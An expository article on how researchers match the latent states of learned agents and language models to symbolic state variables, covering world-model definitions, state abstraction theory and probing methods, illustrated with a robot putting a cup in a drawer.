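# Matching the Latent States of Learned Agents to Symbolic State Variables

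## Latent states and symbolic states in agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that change it. Examples include a robot that clears a table and a program that plays a video game. Many agents now learn their behaviour from data. A learned agent stores whatever information it has about its surroundings as the activations of a neural network, which are long lists of numbers. People describe the same surroundings in words, such as "the drawer is open" or "the cup is in the drawer". Researchers study how far, and in which senses, the numbers and the words correspond, partly for practical reasons.

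Matching an agent's latent states to symbolic variables can help with monitoring, planning and explanation. For monitoring, *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) connected a learned robot policy to a rule-based control program so that the program could catch contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on a plate and inside a drawer. For planning, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that carries a book from a table to a sofa. Once "pick up" and "place" have explicit conditions and effects defined over named variables, a planner can reuse them for a book and a vase together, without anyone programming the combination. Symbolic variables can also help explain a robot's mistakes. "It acted as if the drawer were open" would be such an explanation, provided that something inside the robot corresponds to the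 drawer being open.

### Where an agent's latent state sits

The usual formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which depends on the state but may leave much of it out, and picks an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend on sₜ and aₜ. The agent never receives sₜ itself, only the history of its observations and actions, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from that history and the task to probabilities over actions. The history matters because a single observation can be ambiguous. For example, a camera pointed at a shut drawer returns the same picture whether or not there is a cup inside.

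Since the history keeps growing, most agents work from a summary of it. The latent state is the vector of activations that an agent computes or carries forward at a given step. Its location depends on the architecture.

In a recurrent network it is easy to find. The network keeps one vector and updates it at every step,

zₜ = u(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where training determines the function u. Anything the agent is to remember has to pass through zₜ. Theory also says what an ideal summary would contain, namely the belief: the probability of each possible environment state, given the history. An agent that has the belief needs nothing else from the past in order to act optimally. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks on two families of small navigation tasks. Training never showed the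 networks the belief, only observations, actions and rewards. The researchers then estimated the mutual information between latent state and belief, a measure of how much one tells about the other. As training went on it rose for the variables that mattered to the task and fell for those that did not. A latent state may therefore hold something closer to "the cup is probably in the drawer" than to a plain yes or no, and it may hold very little about things the task never calls for.

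The transformer, the architecture of large language models and many recent robot policies, offers more places to look for latent states. It cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer in a stack then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so every token position has a running sum of its starting vector and all the layers' outputs so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. They note that it has no privileged basis, meaning that rotating the vectors, along with the weight matrices that interact with them, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no general reason to expect a single entry of the vector to represent "the drawer is open". Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*,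 an essay by an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, treats the vector as an opaque object that supports two operations. One can take its dot product with another vector, which gives a single number, or add another vector to it.

Anyone who refers to "the" latent state of a transformer must therefore pick a layer and a token position, or some combination of them. Lu and colleagues studied OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor actions. At any one token position, OpenVLA has 33 candidate latent states: the starting vector and the output of each of its 32 layers. Each candidate is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

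A latent world model adds prediction. On the definition of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, it consists of an encoder, which infers a latent state from the observations and actions so far, and a learned dynamics function, which takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. An agent with such a model can compare actions by their predicted results before it takes any of them. The Dreamer family of agents is a well-known case. Its latent state has a deterministic part dₜ and a random part cₜ:

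- dₜ = f(dₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), the recurrent memory
- ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | dₜ), a prediction of the random part before the observation arrives
- cₜ ~ q(cₜ | dₜ, oₜ), the encoder's estimate once the observation is in

*When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) calls the concatenation of dₜ and cₜ the "model state", and the model predicts rewards and reconstructs images from it. The state has two parts because the environment is only partially observable. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), this design conditions each estimate on the past as well as the current observation, and allows for uncertainty about the state.

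In all these architectures, the latent state belongs to the agent and sₜ to the environment. Zhu warns against confusing the two and notes that they need not correspond one to one, because under partial observability a latent state may represent a belief over many environment states.

### Symbolic states and their labels

A symbolic state is an assignment of values to named variables that describes the environment at a given step. The values can be numbers, such as the horizontal position of the ball in the video game Breakout. In robotics they are mostly true or false, written in notation from classical planning. A predicate is a property or relation with empty places, such as in(?x, ?y). Filling the places with named objects gives a ground atom, such as in(cup, drawer), which is true or false in each state. *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026) defines a state as the set of ground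 atoms true at that moment. *Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded* (2022) defines it as a truth value for every atom that the predicates and objects can form. The two definitions are equivalent if atoms missing from the set count as false.

The number of atoms grows quickly with the number of objects, since a two-place predicate over k objects yields up to k² atoms. A set of n atoms allows 2ⁿ truth assignments, though many of these are physically impossible. For ten simulated pick-and-place tasks, all of the form "pick up the black bowl and place it on the plate", Lu and colleagues needed 224 atoms for the objects and their relations, and 12 more for what the robot was grasping and what it should move towards next.

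Even 224 atoms leave out most of the scene. The atom open(drawer) can be true whether the drawer is ten centimetres out or thirty. Quartey counts this omission as the strength of symbolic planning, because a planner can reason about changes without representing every physical detail. Matching latent states to symbolic states therefore means comparing two partial descriptions of the environment.

The comparison requires the correct value of each variable at every step, recorded alongside the activations. Simulators are the most convenient source of these values. *Mini-BEHAVIOR* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a grid world of household chores that tracks whether a container is open, whether one object is inside another and whether the agent is holding an object. Old video games store similar facts in memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and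 colleagues (2019) used source code and annotated disassemblies to find where each variable was stored in the console's 128 bytes, and labelled 308 variables across 22 games. Lu and colleagues wrote functions that check whether each atom is true in the simulated scene. A real robot has no simulator to supply these values, so in *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, whether each atom was true, and counted the answer "unknown" as false.

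All of these sources involve choices. In one labelled episode from Lu and colleagues, on(bowl, plate) and grasped(bowl) are true in the same frame, presumably because the bowl reaches the plate before the gripper lets go. A detector that waited for the gripper to open would mark on(bowl, plate) as true slightly later. A latent state that perfectly matched one labelling would then be wrong under the other for a few frames.

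### A robot, a cup and a drawer

Suppose a robot has to put away a cup that stands on a table beside a shut drawer. Three variables describe the scene: open(drawer), in(cup, drawer) and holding(cup). The robot needs four steps. The last column of the table gives an invented latent state of only two numbers; a real agent's latent state would have hundreds or thousands.

| Step | What the robot has just done | open(drawer) | in(cup, drawer) | holding(cup) | Latent state |
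|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | false | false | false | (−1, 1) |
| 1 | pulled the drawer open | true | false | false | (0, 2) |
| 2 | picked up the cup | true | false | true | (2, 2) |
| 3 | put the cup in the drawer | true | true | false | (2, 0) |
| 4 | pushed the drawer shut | false | true | false | (1, −1) |

Under the standard rule in planning, each action changes the atoms it affects and leaves the rest unchanged, so open(drawer) stays true through steps 2 and 3 because nothing has touched the drawer. Partial observability becomes a problem at step 4, when the camera shows a shut drawer and a bare table. It would show the same if the cup had rolled off behind the table, so determining whether in(cup, drawer) is true requires the history. A recurrent policy can retain this information between steps, whereas OpenVLA computes each action from the current image and the instruction,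 so it has no record of where the cup went.

One can ask five separate things about a variable such as open(drawer) and the latent state beside it.

In the table, the symbolic variables can be read from the latent state. The drawer is open at exactly the steps where the sum of the two numbers is above 1. The variable in(cup, drawer) is true when the first number minus the second is above 1, and holding(cup) is true when the sum is above 3. The rule for holding(cup) is questionable because any sum above 3 is also above 1, so the cup can never count as held under these rules while the drawer is shut. That situation is ordinary but happens not to occur in the table's five rows. With a real agent, nobody knows such rules beforehand, so researchers train a small model, called a probe, to find them.

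The table can't show whether the agent uses the variable. The robot may reach for the cup after step 1 because the rest of its network depends on the sum of the two numbers. Or another part of the network may work out the drawer's position from the camera image, and the two numbers may play no role in the decision. The table would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, an experimenter can intervene during the run by changing the latent state from (0, 2) to (−1, 1) while leaving the real drawer open, then watch whether the arm goes back to the handle.

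In this example, open(drawer) does not have its own coordinate. The first number is 0 with the drawer open, 1 with it shut and 2 with it open, so no single cut-off on that number separates open from shut, and the second number fails in the same way. If the same five points are described by their sum and difference, however, open(drawer) can be read from the sum alone and in(cup, drawer) from the difference alone, although holding(cup) still has to share the sum with open(drawer). This changes only the axes, not the information, and the choice of axes in a residual stream is arbitrary. Anand and colleagues distinguish explicitness, which is whether a linear rule can recover the variable, from disentanglement, which is the separation of variables within a representation, and they tested only explicitness.

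To serve as a discrete symbol, the variable needs a cut-off that separates true from false. A planner's model of putting the cup away would require open(drawer) and holding(cup) beforehand, and would make in(cup, drawer) true and holding(cup) false afterwards. It could not use a sum of 0.97 directly. With a cut-off at 1, a drawer stuck halfway might give 0.9 in one frame and 1.1 in the next, making the symbol flicker between false and true. Even if the symbol is steady, the cut-off can be in the wrong place. If the cup needs a gap of twelve centimetres and the sum passes 1 at five, the planner will send the robot to put the cup through an opening that is too small.

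One test is whether the variable's value in the latent state changes when the world does. If a person pushes the drawer shut just after the robot has picked up the cup, the sum should fall to 1 or below. If the latent state stays at (2, 2) instead, the robot will go on to lower the cup onto a closed drawer. A stricter test applies to latent world models. Given the latent state (0, 2) and the action "pick up the cup", the dynamics function should return (2, 2), the vector that the encoder produces once the robot has actually picked up the cup. A model can fail this test even if its state variables can be read accurately from the latent state. In a controlled experiment on a simulated cart and pole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the predicted transitions, and control got worse while every state variable remained perfectly readable.

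## What counts as a match, and which variables an agent needs

In the invented drawer example, someone had to choose a rule for getting from two numbers to "the drawer is open". A researcher free to choose any rule could match almost any latent state to almost any variable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition meant to prevent this. They use "world model" to mean only a representation of the world's current state, leaving aside the effects of actions, whereas the definition in *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) also requires the internal state to evolve roughly as the world does.

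### Two routes from the world to a variable

For the drawer, the parts of the definition are as follows.

- The world W is the actual kitchen.
- The observation function α is the camera. It turns the kitchen into an input in X, the space of images.
- The network computes a function f from X to Y, the space of motor commands. Cutting it at some layer gives f = f₂ ∘ f₁, meaning "first f₁, then f₂". The first part turns the image into a latent state in Z, and the second turns the latent state into a command.
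- The model space M holds the simplified description, here 1 if the drawer is open and 0 if not.
- The function g from Z to M is the matching function.
- The function φ₁ from W to M is the description a person would give after looking at the drawer.

The latent state contains a world model when

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

There are two ways to determine whether the kitchen drawer is open. A person can check it directly, or the camera can take a picture, the network can turn the picture into a latent state, and g can compute the answer from that state. The equation holds if both ways give the same answer for every state of the world.

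No choice of g can achieve this for in(cup, drawer) from a single image, because a shut drawer looks the same whether or not the cup is inside. W must therefore include the recent past, and X must include the images taken along the way.

As it stands, the equation is too easy to satisfy. For any g, defining φ₁ as g ∘ f₁ ∘ α makes the two routes agree by construction, even if the resulting "variable" is a meaningless pattern of pixels. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require φ₁ to come from a class of simple functions fixed beforehand. Nobody can write that class down for a real kitchen, so they use functions that a person can understand, which in practice means the judgements of human labellers, and they concede that this is vague.

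Another reason to limit the matching function g is that a large image-recognition network could work out the drawer's position from a latent state that was little more than a copy of the camera image. Its success would show only that f₁ had preserved the information. Tests by intervention have the same problem, since unrestricted maps can provably match anything. Researchers usually restrict g to linear functions, as in linear probing, or to single coordinates. Whether a variable matches depends on which functions are allowed. In the invented example, open(drawer) matches if g can be a linear function with a cut-off, but not if g can use only one of the two numbers.

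### What the other conditions exclude

Even a simple g can find a match when the network has only copied the variable from its input. Suppose the drawer had a sensor that fed its reading to the robot as one input number. Any network that passed the number along would match open(drawer). Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as g could compute the variable directly from the input. Their less obvious example is counts of how often words occur together, which already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. Finding those facts in a network that received such counts as input would be little evidence that the network had learned them.

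A world model is "emergent" if no simple function could compute the state variable from the network's output. This excludes a network trained to report whether the drawer is open, which has to encode something like open(drawer) just before its last step.

The "causal" condition is needed because f₂ might ignore the part of the latent state that g reads. In the strict version, the variable alone determines the output, so some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. For the robot, open(drawer) would have to determine every motor command. The weaker version requires the variable to determine only some aspect of the output, such as whether the arm moves toward the handle or the cup.

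Li, Viégas and Wattenberg apply these definitions to a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. W includes the reviewers and their moods, M is the mood, human labellers supply φ₁, and g depends only on that neuron. The match is emergent, because a single next character does not reveal the mood. When the researchers held the neuron at zero during a run, the network generated negative text, and when they held it at one, it generated positive text. The match is therefore causal in the weaker sense, but not in the strict sense, because mood does not determine the next character. Whether the match is learned depends on the class of functions. No single input character reveals the mood, but a linear function of the words might predict it fairly well, because words like "excellent"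 and "broken" carry much of the sentiment.

The harder case is a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. It makes no mistakes, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it is unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game. Their view differs here from behavioural approaches such as the one in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

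The program satisfies their central equation, and only their other conditions exclude it. Its latent state can be written as a vector with one entry for each row of the table, 1 for the row in use and 0 elsewhere. Every function of the row is linear in this vector, including the contents of each square, so a linear g exists. But the match is not emergent, because the program's output, the next board, nearly contains the current one. The match is also not learned if the input has nine entries per turn, with a 1 for the square just marked, because the board is then a linear function of the input. The sum of a square's entries over the first player's turns, minus the sum over the second player's, is 1 if the first player has the square, −1 if the second player has it, and 0 if it is empty. This rule works for every network with that input, so even a network that kept track of the board would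 fail the condition. Tic-tac-toe is therefore a poor test, and a game such as Othello is a better one because a move can change pieces already on the board.

### Which variables an agent can do without

When no simple g can be found for a variable, the agent may not have needed that variable. Zhu notes that, in general, a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. The theory of state abstraction formalizes this idea by grouping states of the environment, so that an agent working with the groups ignores differences between states in the same group.

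The theory assumes a fully observed Markov decision process (MDP), in which taking action a in state s earns a reward R(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards discounted, if it takes a now and acts optimally from then on. Li, Walsh and Littman set out five kinds of abstraction in 2006, which the same researchers summarise in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman). Three of them matter most for matching. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group under these conditions:

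- to preserve the dynamics, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) for every action a, and each action is equally likely to lead from s₁ and from s₂ into any given group G, that is, Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), summing over the states s′ in G;
- to preserve action values, Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a;
- to preserve the best action, the same action is optimal in s₁ and s₂.

Suppose the robot has two arms and loses one point for each action, and the task ends once the cup is in the shut drawer. The kitchen also has a lamp that is on or off and affects nothing. A glass stands near the drawer, and the robot loses extra points for knocking it over when it is full. The table tilts slightly to the left or right, so a dropped cup rolls to that end, where only the arm on that side can pick it up.

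| Variable | Dynamics | Action values | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| open(drawer), in(cup, drawer), holding(cup) | keep | keep | keep |
| full(glass) | keep | keep | drop |
| tilted_left(table) | keep | drop | drop |
| on(lamp) | drop | drop | drop |

The tilt determines where a dropped cup ends up, so predicting the next state requires knowing the tilt. But picking the cup up again takes one action at either end, so dropping it is equally bad whichever way the table tilts. The glass affects how bad a mistake is, but an optimal robot never makes that mistake.

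An agent can also ignore a variable in some situations but not in others. When the drawer is shut and the cup is outside it, opening the drawer is a best next move whether or not the robot is holding the cup. Under the rules of the invented two-number latent state, the cup can never count as held while the drawer is shut. That would not harm a robot that needed only the best action here, as long as it could see its hands again afterwards.

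Planning requires more than the variables that determine the best action. Walsh and colleagues report that an optimal plan over groups of states that preserve dynamics or action values is also optimal in the original environment, but a plan over groups that preserve only the best action may not be. In their small grid world, the horizontal position alone determined the best action, yet a planner that knew only the horizontal position produced a bad plan.

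MDP homomorphisms allow still more grouping, because they let actions change names. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, map each state s to a state σ(s) of a smaller MDP, and each action a available in s to an action τₛ(a). Rewards must stay the same, and the transition probabilities of the smaller MDP must satisfy

P′(σ(s), τₛ(a), σ(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″),

where the sum runs over all states s″ that σ maps to the same place as s′. In the kitchen, "cup at the left end, use the left arm" and "cup at the right end, use the right arm" can both become "cup at an end, use the near arm". The tilt then drops out even though the dynamics survive. An optimal policy for the smaller MDP translates back into an optimal policy for the original.

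Exact groupings are rare, since, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out, many environments contain no two situations that are exactly alike. Ravindran and Barto bound the loss from an approximate grouping by

2/(1−γ) · (Kᵣ + γ/(1−γ) · D · Kₚ/2),

where γ is the discount factor, Kᵣ the largest error in the rewards, Kₚ the largest total error in the transition probabilities and D the range of rewards in the smaller MDP. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, exact rewards between 0 and 1, and Kₚ = 0.1, it allows a loss of 9, when the worst possible loss is 10.

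### Full state or goal-relevant state in language models

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) used these levels to examine large language models. Some earlier probing studies had recovered the state of a described world, and others had failed to. Li, Cao and Cheung suspected that the studies had mixed up variables that a task needs with those it does not.

In one text-based task, a model moves objects between containers until the scene matches a target description. The full state records where every object is, while coarser descriptions include which object to handle next and where it lies relative to the agent. Researchers designed the task so that three levels of abstraction differed, and trained probes to predict each level from the activations at the last token before the model chose an action. They tested models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral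 and Phi-3 families. Models that fine-tuning or better pre-training had made reasonably good at the task tended to encode goal-relevant abstractions rather than the full state and its dynamics. Models that performed near chance encoded none of the levels well.

There is another possible explanation for a poor score on the full state. The description of the initial scene stays in the prompt, and a transformer can attend to it when needed, so the last token's latent state need not hold a copy. The models are also several generations old. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) provides later evidence from language-model agents of a different design, which work from learned programs that keep an explicit record of state and discard the raw text. For a household search task, the program kept variables such as the current location, the places already searched and what the agent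 was carrying. For a science task, it kept a bounded model of the objects present and their locations. Hiding parts of the record lowered success by up to 36.1 percentage points, so the agents did depend on it. This fits the idea that the task determines what an agent keeps, although these variables are stored in a readable program rather than in activations.

### What capable agents must encode

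If an agent faces many different tasks, it can drop fewer variables. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem along these lines. Here a world model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, not a representation of its current state. The premises are:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
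- The agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, with n greater than 1, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

It follows that the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

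√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate a probability. Suppose the drawer sticks, and a pull opens it with probability 0.7. To satisfy its goal, the agent can aim for either at most r openings or more than r openings in 100 pulls on the shut drawer. When r is small, "more than r" is more likely. An optimal agent switches to "at most r" once r reaches the median number of openings, about 70, so an observer can work out the 0.7 from where the agent switches. A less reliable agent switches less exactly. For δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.07 with n = 100, and about 0.23 with n = 10.

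The length of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent's goals concern only the state immediately after its next action, even an optimal policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. Doing well on every goal seems less essential in practice. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely on some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly as 1/√n.

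Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's learned action values instead of its choices. For a goal g with reward r, these values should satisfy the Bellman equation

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where the sum runs over next states s′, and V(s′, g) is the value of continuing from s′ under the agent's policy. Reinforcement learning normally treats P as fixed and looks for Q. Letcher and colleagues take Q, the policy and the rewards as given and look for P. With finitely many states, each goal supplies one linear equation, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the next states. If the environment is random, as many goals as there are states will do, provided the equations are independent. If it is deterministic, one goal is enough for almost any reward function.

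The tilted table is an exception to "almost any". If the robot's only goal is to put the cup away, both ends of the table have the same value, so the action values can't be used to tell which way a dropped cup rolls. If the robot is also trained to leave the cup at the left end, the two ends have different values. Extra goals therefore make the robot need a variable that it could drop in the original task.

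Letcher and colleagues tested the method on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, using an agent trained to reach just four positions. The recovered model had a normalised squared error of only 0.00012, although the error in the agent's action values was much larger, at 0.57. Policies planned inside the recovered model were close to optimal even for reaching a target velocity, which training had never rewarded. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, they recovered nearly the same model from an agent trained on positions and another trained on velocities. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Both agents may have learned the same slightly wrong dynamics, or the extraction method may have added the same error to both models.

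### Recoverable from behaviour, readable from activations

It is tempting to conclude that any capable agent must have a variable such as open(drawer) somewhere in its activations. Neither result supports that.

A robot could be controlled by a table that lists the best action for every situation and every goal. This robot meets all of Richens and colleagues' premises, so one can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. But its only intermediate state between input and action is a row number. Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This holds for the activations taken together across all the goals one might give the agent. Recovering the 0.7 requires comparing the agent's choices for many values of r, and no single latent state has to contain the number.

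The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which removes the problem that makes latent states interesting. Since open(drawer) is part of the input, a match to it would not count as learned. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, such as whether the cup is in the shut drawer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case, but Letcher and colleagues do not.

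The best reason to expect readable variables is that a network with far fewer parameters than the table has entries must reuse its computations across goals, and a shared variable for the drawer would be an efficient way to do so. This argument is plausible, but it is not part of either proof. Richens and colleagues also state explicitly that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

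Behaviour can also reveal less than the activations contain. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know its environment well and still plan badly, in which case probing could find knowledge that their method would miss. Language models may be an example. According to *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Lepori and colleagues have argued that these models may not be able to access the representations they form from their context when making later predictions.

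## Reading state variables from activations with probes

A variable is decodable from a latent state if a probe of a stated kind, fitted to some episodes, predicts the variable in new episodes better than suitable baselines do. Most disputes about probing concern which probes to allow or which baselines to use. Decodability is a narrow property. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) call it informativeness in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, and found that image and speech models with similar probe scores could differ substantially in how their representations responded to changes in the input.

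### Fitting a probe

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Run the trained agent for many episodes. At every step, save its latent state z and the true value y of each atom, 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Set some whole episodes aside for testing.
3. Fit the probe to the remaining episodes, leaving the agent's own weights frozen.
4. Compare the probe's predictions with the labels in the test episodes.

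Researchers have used probes to read state variables from networks that play Othello, from OpenVLA and from world-model agents such as DreamerV3. The training and test data need to come from different episodes because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If frame 100 is in the training data and frame 101 is in the test data, a probe can get frame 101 right by memorising frame 100.

For each atom, the standard linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

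p = σ(w · z + b).

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the N training frames,

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 whether the atom is true or false, while a prediction of 0.99 for a false atom gives a loss of 4.6. In the invented kitchen example, w = (1, 1) and b = −1, so the probe classifies the drawer as open when the two numbers in the latent state add up to more than 1. The latent state (0, 2) gives σ(1) = 0.73, which the probe classifies as open, and (1, −1) gives σ(−1) = 0.27, which it classifies as not open.

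A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one or more hidden layers between the latent state and the output. It can find variables that a linear probe misses, including some combinations of two variables that the linear probe can read separately. In the kitchen example, "the drawer is open and the hand is empty" is true at steps 1 and 3. The sum of the two numbers is 2 at those steps and 0 or 4 at the others, and no linear rule separates the two groups. An MLP can separate them with two hidden units that compute max(0, sum − 2) and max(0, 2 − sum), because their outputs add up to 0 at the true steps and 2 at the false ones.

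### Accuracy, F1 and R-squared

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is misleading for rare events. Suppose holding(cup) is true in 3% of 10,000 test frames. A "probe" that always predicts "false" without using the latent state is 97% accurate. The table compares it with a hypothetical probe that finds most of the frames where holding(cup) is true but also raises some false alarms.

| | Always "false" | Invented probe |
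|---|---|---|
| True frames found | 0 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| False alarms | 0 of 9,700 | 291 of 9,700 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 88.5% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.58 |

By accuracy, the useless probe wins. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the true frames the probe gets right and the false frames it gets right, so any constant answer scores 50%. F1 combines precision, the share of "true" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true frames found:

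F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The hypothetical probe has 80% recall but only 45% precision. A safety monitor built on it would be wrong more than half the time it reported a held cup, even though the probe's balanced accuracy is 88.5%.

For numerical variables, such as how far the drawer is open, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The score depends on how much the variable moves. If the opening varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a typical error of 1 centimetre gives an R² of 0.99. If the standard deviation is only 1 centimetre, the same error gives 0.

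### What the controls rule out

One possible explanation for a high balanced accuracy is that the variable was already easy to read from the input. Fitting the same kind of probe to the raw pixels or sensor readings tests this. With a fixed camera, for example, the same few pixels may change colour whenever the drawer opens, and a linear probe on the image would then do about as well as one on the latent state.

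The architecture may also preserve the variable without any training. The control for this is to probe the same network with random weights. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, keeps a good deal of information about where things are even when the filters are random.

Shuffling the labels among frames estimates chance performance and can expose a leak between training and test data. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeated the shuffle ten times and, for numerical variables, reported the real probe's reduction in error as a fraction of the shuffled-label error. However, shuffling cannot show whether a probe is too powerful, because shuffled labels follow no pattern that carries over to new episodes. Even a probe that had memorised every training frame would score at chance on the test frames.

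Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control on which memorising does help. They probed ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags, so "table" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurred. Because words from the training sentences recur in the test sentences, a probe with enough capacity can learn the random tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

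| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy.

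An agent has no vocabulary, so a control task for agents needs something else that recurs across episodes. The time step is a natural choice. If the drawer is open at steps 1 to 3 in every run of the kitchen task, a probe that reads only a step counter from the latent state would predict open(drawer) perfectly.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on language models to predict whether patching, which means copying activations from one run into another, would succeed for a given point in a chain of reasoning. Patching succeeded more often for earlier points, so a probe could score well just by reading the position. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could read the position. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which should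 make no difference to a probe that reads only the position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with average AUROC gains of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

In the kitchen, the drawer's position at a given step is the same in every run, so the within-step shuffle would leave every label unchanged and selectivity would be zero. To learn anything, an experimenter would need runs in which the drawer sticks or somebody pushes it shut.

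Some researchers have criticised control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) note in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the ideal model for the random tags is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the probe is responsible for a high control score. Its probe reached 74% on random tags, although other tests in the paper had suggested that it was selective. The paper's explanation is that the language model's own representations may encode the information needed for the control task. Similarly, an agent that keeps an accurate step counter would raise the control score of any probe that used time steps.

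### The information argument

Pimentel and colleagues also have a more basic objection to probing. Let X be everything the agent has observed and done so far, Z the latent state it computes from X, and Y the variable of interest. By the data-processing inequality,

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information. Computation can lose information about Y but never add any. For language models they argue that the two sides are equal, since a network will practically never turn two different sentences into the same vectors, and one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence. A perfect probe would then do exactly as well on the latent state as on the input. Its score would reveal something about language and nothing about the network. A perfect probe on the robot would likewise show only whether the camera images determine the drawer's position.

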